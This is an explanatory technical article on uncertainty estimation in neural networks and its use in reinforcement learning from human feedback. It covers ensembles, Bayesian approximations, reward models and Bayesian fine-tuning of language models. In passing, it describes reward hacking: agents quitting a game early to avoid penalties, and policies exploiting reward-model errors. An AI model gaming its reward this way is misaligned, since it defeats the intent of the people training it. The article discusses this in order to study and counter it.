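# Uncertainty estimation in neural networks and reinforcement learning from incremental human feedback

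## What is model uncertainty, and what is incremental human feedback?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Uncertainty estimation measures how well those examples support each output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses neural networks to train an agent, a program that chooses actions, on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer defined in advance. Feedback is incremental when the judgements arrive during training and change the agent before people give the next ones.

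The two subjects are connected because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. A few thousand judgements must be used to predict people's views of everything the agent might do, so some predictions rest on good evidence and others on almost none. Uncertainty estimation is an attempt to identify which predictions are well supported.

### Why a confident output is not evidence of knowledge

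A network that sorts inputs into classes computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. With two classes, this reduces to the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two scores. Training raises the probability of the correct class on the training examples. On similar inputs, the probabilities may be well calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies, but training does not directly constrain the scores on dissimilar inputs.

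A neural network can be badly overconfident on inputs far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, and softmax converts this growing gap into a probability approaching 1. The proof covers almost every direction and needs only a mild condition on the weights.

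Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the experiments gave similar results. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On test photographs, the network gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 and had an error rate of about 9%. The average was 0.800 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Spreading the probability evenly would have given each class 0.1.

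*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) traces the problem mainly to the habit of settling on a single set of weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and they can disagree sharply about an input unlike anything in it. The Bayesian remedy keeps all of them, weighted by plausibility. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data $\mathcal{D}$ to get the posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. Predictions then average over the posterior:

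$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. A substitute that requires relatively little computation is an ensemble, which consists of several networks, or several output heads on one network, trained on the same task. Their disagreement can be used to estimate the spread of the posterior.

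### Two kinds of uncertainty

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data itself, such as disagreement among raters, and remains however much data is collected. A model that gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer one answer to another could be uncertain for either reason. People may be evenly split, or nearly everyone may prefer the same answer and the model has too little data to tell which.

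A single averaged probability cannot distinguish uncertainty due to randomness in the labels from uncertainty due to a lack of data. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) illustrates this with three classes. At the point midway between the classes, the true label is nearly equally likely to be any of the three. Far away along a chosen path, the true label is practically certain, but the model has seen no data there. The predictive entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, reaches its maximum at both points.

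Separating them requires a look at the members of the ensemble one by one. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of yes, entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when $p = 0.5$. With $M$ members that give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

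The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived this split for networks with a distribution over their weights. Four pairs of models illustrate this split.

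| Predictions of the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top three pairs all average 0.5, so anyone who saw only the average would treat them alike. When the models give 0.05 and 0.95, a single observed answer is strong evidence about which model is right. A yes raises the odds on the model that gave 0.95 from even to 19 to 1. When both models give 0.5, the answer is as unpredictable as it can be, but observing it leaves the odds unchanged.

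When the output is a number instead of a class, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their mean predictions. If two models predict scores of 1 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the total variance is 1.5, of which 1 is epistemic.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic but dispute the labels, arguing that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. A learner that considers every probability of yes from 0 to 1 equally likely has a mutual information of only about 0.28 bit. A learner that has narrowed the probability down to exactly 0 or exactly 1 gets the full 1 bit, although it arguably knows more. Similarly, the models at 0.3 and 0.7 disagree about which answer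 is more likely, yet their epistemic term is small. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate. If the true probability behind the pair at 0.05 and 0.95 is 0.5, the real aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, not the 0.29 the formula gives.

A deeper objection concerns the word "reducible". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that nothing in the formula refers to learning or to how much data is available, so it does not call the mutual information epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the mutual information as an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, but notes that this estimate can have a large error.

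*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. All the training data comes from location 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At location 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at location 0. The epistemic uncertainty about the label at location 1 is one full bit, and it stays at one bit however many examples arrive from location 0. One example from location 1 removes it entirely. The definition above specifies more of the *right* data because whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one can collect.

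The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall under either heading, depending on the class of model and the features it receives. For example, if two groups of people giving feedback reliably prefer different answers, a model can only treat the difference as noise unless it receives the rater's identity as an input.

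The decomposition is still useful because it distinguishes cases where the models make confident but conflicting predictions from cases where they all make similarly uncertain ones, which a single probability cannot do. However, it seems safer to read the epistemic term as a measure of disagreement among the particular models trained than as a direct measure of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

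### Rewards, policies and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and in a language model it is the network that assigns probabilities to the next word.

Usually a programmer writes the reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is hard because success in many tasks is difficult to measure formally, and an agent will exploit any difference between the reward function and what the programmer intended. One of their examples is agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. People often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to define it, so the alternative is to collect their judgements and use them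 to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a behaviour or response is.

If the judgements are comparisons, the usual link between them and a numerical reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y$ to

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ averaged over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the response the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other one.

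The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the result. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out that two members of an ensemble can therefore agree on every preference but give rewards at different overall levels, and that a naive measure of their spread would count that offset as uncertainty. For this reason, its ensembles include a training term that pulls rewards towards zero.

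The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that only the choice between responses is random. RewardUQ notes that, under this assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some researchers instead give each reward its own random noise, which pulls predicted preferences closer to 50%.

Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on it. Designers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

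$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty restrains the policy everywhere alike, whether the reward model has good evidence for a particular score or none.

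### The form and timing of feedback

Besides comparing options, a person can give a scalar signal, such as a grade or a press of a "good" or "bad" button, or correct the agent by supplying the action it should have taken. Kaufmann and colleagues list further forms, including rankings, advice in ordinary language and implicit signals. Scalars are quick to give, but the person has to apply the same scale each time. Comparisons do not need a scale, but a simple choice does not record how much better the preferred option was. Corrections give the most detail and usually take the most work.

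Any of these forms of feedback can be collected offline or incrementally. With offline feedback, people judge a fixed set of behaviours, and the reward model learns from their judgements before the policy trains against that model. RewardUQ describes this order as the standard process for language models. Incremental feedback can come in rounds, where people judge a batch of the agent's current behaviour, the models update, and the new policy produces the next batch. It can also be continuous, with an update whenever a judgement arrives. Continuous feedback does not require a person to watch constantly. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on systems in which the agent carries on without waiting for an answer.

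The difference affects uncertainty because a fixed dataset covers the behaviour of some earlier policy. As training changes the policy, it produces behaviour that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The result can resemble Young's example on a larger scale, where more judgements of the old behaviour may not reduce uncertainty about the new behaviour. Incremental feedback makes it possible to collect judgements of the current policy's behaviour.

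### What to ask, and what to distrust

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues presented scarce human oversight as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In one setting they discussed, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount, the agent receives feedback on only some of its experiences. Uncertainty estimates can help by guiding query selection, the choice of which behaviours to show a person.

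If two reward models predict gaps of +2.9 and −2.9 for one pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry formula turns these into preferences of about 95% and 5%. If both models predict a gap of zero for another pair, each gives a preference of 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a person's answer would be strong evidence for one model over the other only on the first pair. Depeweg and colleagues showed that the expected information an answer gives about the weights is exactly the epistemic term. They tested choosing data points by epistemic uncertainty on three small artificial problems, using networks with two 20-unit layers and 150 rounds of data collection. This worked better than choosing by total uncertainty on two of the problems. On the third, the two measures rose and fell together, and the results were about the same. None of the problems involved human raters, but the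 results suggest that the decomposition should help when noise is high in some places and ignorance is high in others.

The other use of uncertainty estimates comes after people have given feedback, when a policy is trained on the reward model's predictions. Training pushes the policy toward high predicted rewards, including those that are high only because the reward model is wrong. Exploiting these errors is called reward hacking. An agent with an uncertainty estimate can apply pessimism, which means lowering a predicted reward where the reward model is uncertain. For example, suppose one response has a predicted reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 across the ensemble, and another has 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives 0.5 and 1.3, so the second response now ranks higher. The first response is still the more useful one to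 show to a person, because the reward model is less certain about it.

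## How can one neural network estimate its own uncertainty?

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, and Bayes' rule connects that setting to the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)} .$$

Here $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training data. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

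$$-\log p(w\mid\mathcal D) = -\log p(\mathcal D\mid w) - \log p(w) + \log p(\mathcal D).$$

The first term on the right is the usual training loss, summed over the examples. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the variance), the second term equals $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus a constant. This is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The last term does not depend on the weights, so minimising the training loss plus weight decay finds a peak of the posterior, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015).

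A best estimate alone does not show how uncertain it is. Ten coin flips and ten thousand can give the same best estimate of a coin's bias, although ten thousand rule out many more alternatives. In principle, Bayes' rule suits incremental feedback well, because the posterior after one batch of judgements can serve as the prior for the next, but computing even one posterior is difficult.

### Variational inference

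Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w\mid\theta)$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the two are close. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,p] = \mathbb E_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior leaves the unknown $p(\mathcal D)$ as a constant, so training can ignore it and minimise

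$$\mathcal F(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w\mid\theta)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big].$$

The first term pulls $q$ towards the prior and the second rewards weights that fit the data. Only the second grows with the number of examples, so more data makes $q$ narrower.

Bayes by Backprop, Blundell and colleagues' version, gives every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. At each training step, the algorithm draws a standard normal number $\epsilon$ for each weight, sets $w = \mu + s\epsilon$, and runs the network with those weights. Because $w$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $s$, the algorithm can update both using the usual gradient calculation. A prediction is the average of the outputs from several draws.

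The method doubles the number of parameters. Each training step also took about twice as long as one with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with this method, with two layers of 1,200 units, had an error rate of 1.32%, against 1.88% with ordinary training and 1.36% with dropout. However, the 1.32% result depended on a prior that mixed a wide Gaussian with a narrow one. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the error rate was 2.04%, worse than with ordinary training.

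Blundell and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty helped an agent explore. At each step, the agent saw a description of a mushroom and chose whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom earned a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one earned either 5 or −35 with equal probability, and declining earned 0. The agent used Thompson sampling, which means drawing weights from $q$, taking the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and updating $q$ on the result. A conventional agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. The agent using Thompson sampling tried both options from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

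Variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, as Blundell and colleagues acknowledge, although they saw no harm from this in their experiments. One reason is that the KL divergence penalises $q$ heavily for covering weights that are implausible under the posterior, but only lightly for leaving out plausible ones. Another is that independent Gaussians cannot represent weights that vary together. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The closest pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations of 0.44. If a prediction is the sum of the two weights, its true standard deviation is 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62.

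### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already finished training. David MacKay first applied it to neural networks in 1992, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). Let $L(w)$ be the regularised loss and $\hat w$ the weights that minimise it. The slope at the minimum is zero, so nearby

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w),$$

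where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximate posterior is therefore

$$q(w) = \mathcal N\big(\hat w,\; H^{-1}\big).$$

The more steeply the loss rises around the minimum, the fewer other weights are plausible and the narrower the Gaussian is.

A model with a single weight shows the calculation in full. The probability of yes for an input $x$ is $\sigma(wx)$, so the logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid, is $wx$. The data consists of 100 examples at $x=1$, half labelled yes and half no, and the prior precision is 1. By symmetry the best weight is 0, which gives $p=0.5$. Each example contributes $x^2p(1-p) = 0.25$ to the second derivative and the prior contributes 1, so

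$$H = 100\times 0.25 + 1 = 26 .$$

The standard deviation of the weight is $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$. At $x=1$ the logit has the same standard deviation, and moving it one standard deviation either way changes the probability only to 45% or 55%. At $x=5$, far from the data, the logit's standard deviation is five times larger, 0.98, and the same move changes the probability to 27% or 73%. The best estimate is 50% at both inputs, but the evidence for it is much stronger at $x=1$.

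The calculation assumes that the model has the right form. If all 100 labels had been yes, the best weight would be about 3.36, with a standard deviation of 0.49. At $x=-1$, where there is no data, the predicted probability of yes would then be about 3%, with fairly small uncertainty. This prediction relies on the logit being proportional to $x$, and the posterior over $w$ doesn't account for the possibility that it isn't.

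For a large network, the main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical versions keep only part of its structure or apply the method to only some of the weights, such as those in the last layer. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found that such versions performed about as well as other approximations to the posterior, typically with much less computation. It also showed that a partial version can improve the uncertainty estimates of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

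A Gaussian can also fit the posterior badly away from the peak. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) recounts that earlier researchers got poor results because the approximation placed much of its probability on weights that the true posterior makes very unlikely. The usual remedy treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights:

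$$f(x,w)\approx f(x,\hat w)+J(x)\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The output's variance is then $J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^\top$. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) suggests why this helps. The common shortcut for computing $H$ already treats the network as linear, so putting the sampled weights back into the original network mixes two different models. In the one-weight example the logit really is linear in $w$, and the problem does not arise.

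### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random set of a network's units during training to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off for predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The same input goes through the network several times, with a new random set switched off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the variance across passes estimates the epistemic uncertainty. For numerical outputs, a separate noise term accounts for the aleatoric uncertainty. Ten passes were enough for a reasonable estimate of the average, and the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

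Gal and Ghahramani justified this by linking dropout to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a covariance function that determines how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into another. Gal and Ghahramani treated the randomly thinned networks as draws from an approximate posterior $q$, and derived the usual dropout loss with weight decay as an estimate of the variational objective for a deep Gaussian process. On this account, training with dropout is a form of variational inference.

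One of their tests used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, a network with dropout turned off confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout left on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the spread of predictions grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units. The spread stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. The estimated uncertainty far from the data therefore depends on the type of unit as well as on the data.

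In Gal and Ghahramani's reinforcement learning experiment, a simulated agent with nine "eyes" moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward at red circles and losing it at green ones. A conventional version of the agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise acted at random. The other version used Thompson sampling, with a single dropout pass for each decision. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the conventional agent. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still sampling random moves, whereas the conventional agent had stopped exploring.

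One would expect that plateau from an objection Ian Osband raised in 2016. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), he objected that the dropout posterior does not concentrate as the amount of data grows, although a Bayesian posterior should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. Training with dropout minimises an average loss, and copying every example leaves that average unchanged. The trained weights and the dropout rate therefore stay the same, and so does the spread. In the logistic example above, by contrast, doubling the 100 examples would raise $H$ to 51 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.14.

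Osband and colleagues call their proof "somewhat contrived". It also holds the weight penalty fixed relative to the average loss, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation divides the penalty by the number of examples. But the problem does not depend on that detail. Consider a network with one unit, no weight penalty and a dropout rate of 0.1, trained on examples whose input and label are always 1. If its weight is $m$, it outputs $m$ on 90% of passes and 0 on the rest, so its expected squared error is

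$$0.9\,(m-1)^2 + 0.1 .$$

The best weight is $m=1$ and the standard deviation across passes is 0.3, whether the network has trained on ten examples or ten million. Dividing the computation among more units would reduce the standard deviation, but that reduction would reflect the network's width, not the amount of evidence.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a defect. With a fixed rate, a network could eliminate its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights to zero, and then it could not fit the data. They instead learn the rate for each layer by gradient descent, using a smooth substitute for the on-off masks. One term in the loss pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence is proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ examples, so more data allows a lower rate. In a test on a straight line with added noise, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5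 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty shrank, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

Osband and colleagues respond that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data but gives no guarantee about the size of the error with finite data. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* goes further and derives a similar training objective from a model that includes the dropout noise as an assumption. If the noise is part of the model, there is no reason to expect it to shrink with data. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) argues that training cannot be minimising the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and a smooth posterior, because that divergence is undefined. Dropout gives a positive probability to weights of exactly zero, but a smooth posterior gives any single value a probability of zero.

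The objection seems correct for dropout at a fixed rate. This matters for an agent that collects feedback as it goes, because its uncertainty needs to fall where people have answered many questions. Learning the rate improves the estimate, but each rate applies to a whole layer, so a learned rate does not by itself distinguish inputs with a lot of feedback from those with little.

Osband and colleagues identify a further problem for agents that learn long-term values. These agents usually estimate the value of one state from their own estimate for the next. Suppose the next state's value $Y$ is uncertain, and training fits an independent random estimate $X$ to it by squared error. The expected loss is

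$$\mathbb E\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The loss is smallest when $\mathrm{Var}(X)=0$, so the earlier state ends up with no uncertainty even though its value depends entirely on an uncertain one. Better inference within each state would not fix this, because the loss itself causes the problem.

### Networks that output a distribution

Instead of varying the weights, a network can output a description of its uncertainty directly. The simplest version has two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$. Training minimises the negative log probability of the observed number $y$ under the corresponding Gaussian:

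$$\tfrac12\log v(x) + \frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\,v(x)} .$$

Training penalizes the network for predicting a small variance when its error is large or a large variance when its error is small. If half the raters give a certain kind of response a 4 and the other half give it a 6, the best outputs are a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, no matter how many ratings are collected.

This variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The loss does not constrain it where there are no examples. In a test by Blundell and colleagues, an ordinary network trained with a Gaussian loss reduced its variance to zero in regions without data. Engineers can estimate both kinds of uncertainty by combining a variance output with dropout, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Deep Learning and Conformal prediction* (2024) describes. Each dropout pass then counts as one model in the variance decomposition from the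 previous section.

Evidential networks are designed to estimate a prediction and its uncertainty in one pass. For classification, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, there are two positive parameters, which act roughly like counts of evidence for each class. Parameters of 2 and 2 give a mean probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while 50 and 50 give the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.05. In principle, the network could output small parameters for unfamiliar inputs and large ones for inputs with good evidence.

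The trouble is how to train it. Let $Q$ be the predicted distribution over the probability $p$ of yes, with mean $\bar p$, and let $y$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Evidential networks commonly average an ordinary loss over $Q$. For squared error,

$$\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (\bar p-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(p).$$

As with the value estimates above, the variance only adds to the loss, so training drives it to zero. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that this happens for any convex loss. In its coin-tossing example, the best prediction puts all its weight on the observed frequency of heads, however many tosses there are.

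Designers therefore add a penalty $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\Vert\,Q_0]$ that keeps $Q$ close to a uniform distribution $Q_0$. This prevents the collapse, but $\kappa$ then determines the reported uncertainty. For a coin that has come up heads half the time, if the log loss is averaged over the tosses and $\kappa=0.1$, the best $Q$ is a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 6, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. This is the correct posterior after 10 tosses with a uniform prior, but the loss gives the same $Q$ after 10,000 tosses, when the correct standard deviation is 0.005. To match Bayes' rule, $\kappa$ would have to shrink as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tosses.

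Other losses cannot remove the difficulty. For ordinary probabilities, there are proper losses, such as the log loss, whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for an equivalent that would reward an honest report of epistemic uncertainty, and concluded that no meaningful one exists. The obstacle is visible in the expected loss. If a learner's belief is $Q$ and it reports $\hat Q$, then

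$$\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[L(\hat Q,y)\big] = \mathbb E_{y\sim \bar p}\big[L(\hat Q,y)\big],$$

so the belief affects the expected loss only through its mean.

Suppose one learner knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it has either two heads or two tails but not which. Both expect heads with a probability of 50%. If a loss compares a prediction with only one label, such as the result of one toss, every report has the same expected loss for both learners. No such loss can therefore make the honest report uniquely best for both. Two tosses of the same coin would help distinguish the cases, because the fair coin gives matching results half the time and the other coin always does. For human feedback, this is a reason to ask more than one person about the same pair of responses.

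Evidential networks are fast and may still give higher uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. But the size of these estimates depends on the penalty and the network's design at least as much as on the data. Bengs and colleagues argue that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior. Variational and Laplace methods depend on a prior, but the prior is explicit and their objectives reduce its influence as data arrives.

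### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-aware methods also work in one pass, estimating uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training examples. Joost van Amersfoort's *Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) developed two of them. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how far an input's internal features lie from a typical point for each class, and a later method, DUE, replaces this with a Gaussian process on the features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, whose output layer also approximates a Gaussian process. All these methods need the features to preserve distance, because otherwise a network can map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. To preserve distance, DUQ adds a penalty on the network's gradients, while SNGP rescales the weights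 of its hidden layers. SNGP makes predictions only slightly slower.

Distance from the training data is still an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because an input can be unusual in ways that don't affect the answer. Osband and colleagues give a similar example in which rewards depend linearly on the input and an input's rarity is a poor measure of uncertainty about its reward. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) recommends using both distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

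### Fine-tuned language models

Van Amersfoort observed that researchers with a fixed computing budget had so far always chosen a larger model over a more Bayesian one. Most current work on language models avoids this choice by leaving nearly all the weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they have about 65,000 entries. Bayesian versions estimate a posterior over this correction only.

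Fine-tuning on limited data can increase both accuracy and overconfidence. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions with two possible answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on one of the smaller training sets raised accuracy from 51% to 76%. But the average negative log probability of the correct answer, for which lower is better, rose from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning each answer a probability of 50% every time would have scored 0.69.

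Their benchmark tests the following methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, alongside ensembles and ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | What varies between predictions | When the spread is set |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | The correction's weights, using the curvature at the trained values | After training |
| TFB | The correction's weights, using one noise level for the whole model | After training |
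| BLoB | Each entry of $A$, with its own mean and variance | During training |
| ScalaBL | A short list of numbers, one per rank, placed between $B$ and $A$ | During training |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks at a rate of 0.1 | Fixed in advance |

BLoB is Bayes by Backprop applied to $A$. ScalaBL needs fewer extra parameters because it treats only a few numbers per layer as uncertain. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reports that ScalaBL adds only about 1,000 parameters in total. TFB searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. This takes little compute, but the tolerance partly determines how large the uncertainty estimate is.

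Samplawski and colleagues, some of whom developed ScalaBL, consider BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL the most promising. Samples from these methods often did better than ensembles and took less time to train. Laplace-LoRA gave inconsistent results and needed far more memory as the models grew. Researchers are still interested in Laplace approximations, and the software library *laplax* (2025) is meant for those who want to improve them. Dropout remains a common baseline. Their benchmark includes no evidential or distance-aware methods.

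The advantage of Bayesian methods over simpler corrections is often small. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data to improve calibration. On a standard set of science questions, it did about as well as BLoB and TFB, and it needs one pass per prediction, while the sampling methods used ten. The Bayesian methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. On medical images with heavy added noise, BLoB, TFB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA were all much less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning was, and temperature scaling was again competitive.

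Newer variants aim to use fewer computing resources or to make uncertainty respond more closely to the input. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, applied a method based on Gaussian processes to models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Training took about 1.2 times the computing resources of ordinary LoRA, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by up to 84%. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, made the noise in the weights depend on the input. When they predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, their uncertainty estimates tracked the actual errors more closely than those from an ensemble of LoRA models. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, used a modified form of dropout that randomly masks whole ranks of the correction. They report good calibration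 with no loss of accuracy.

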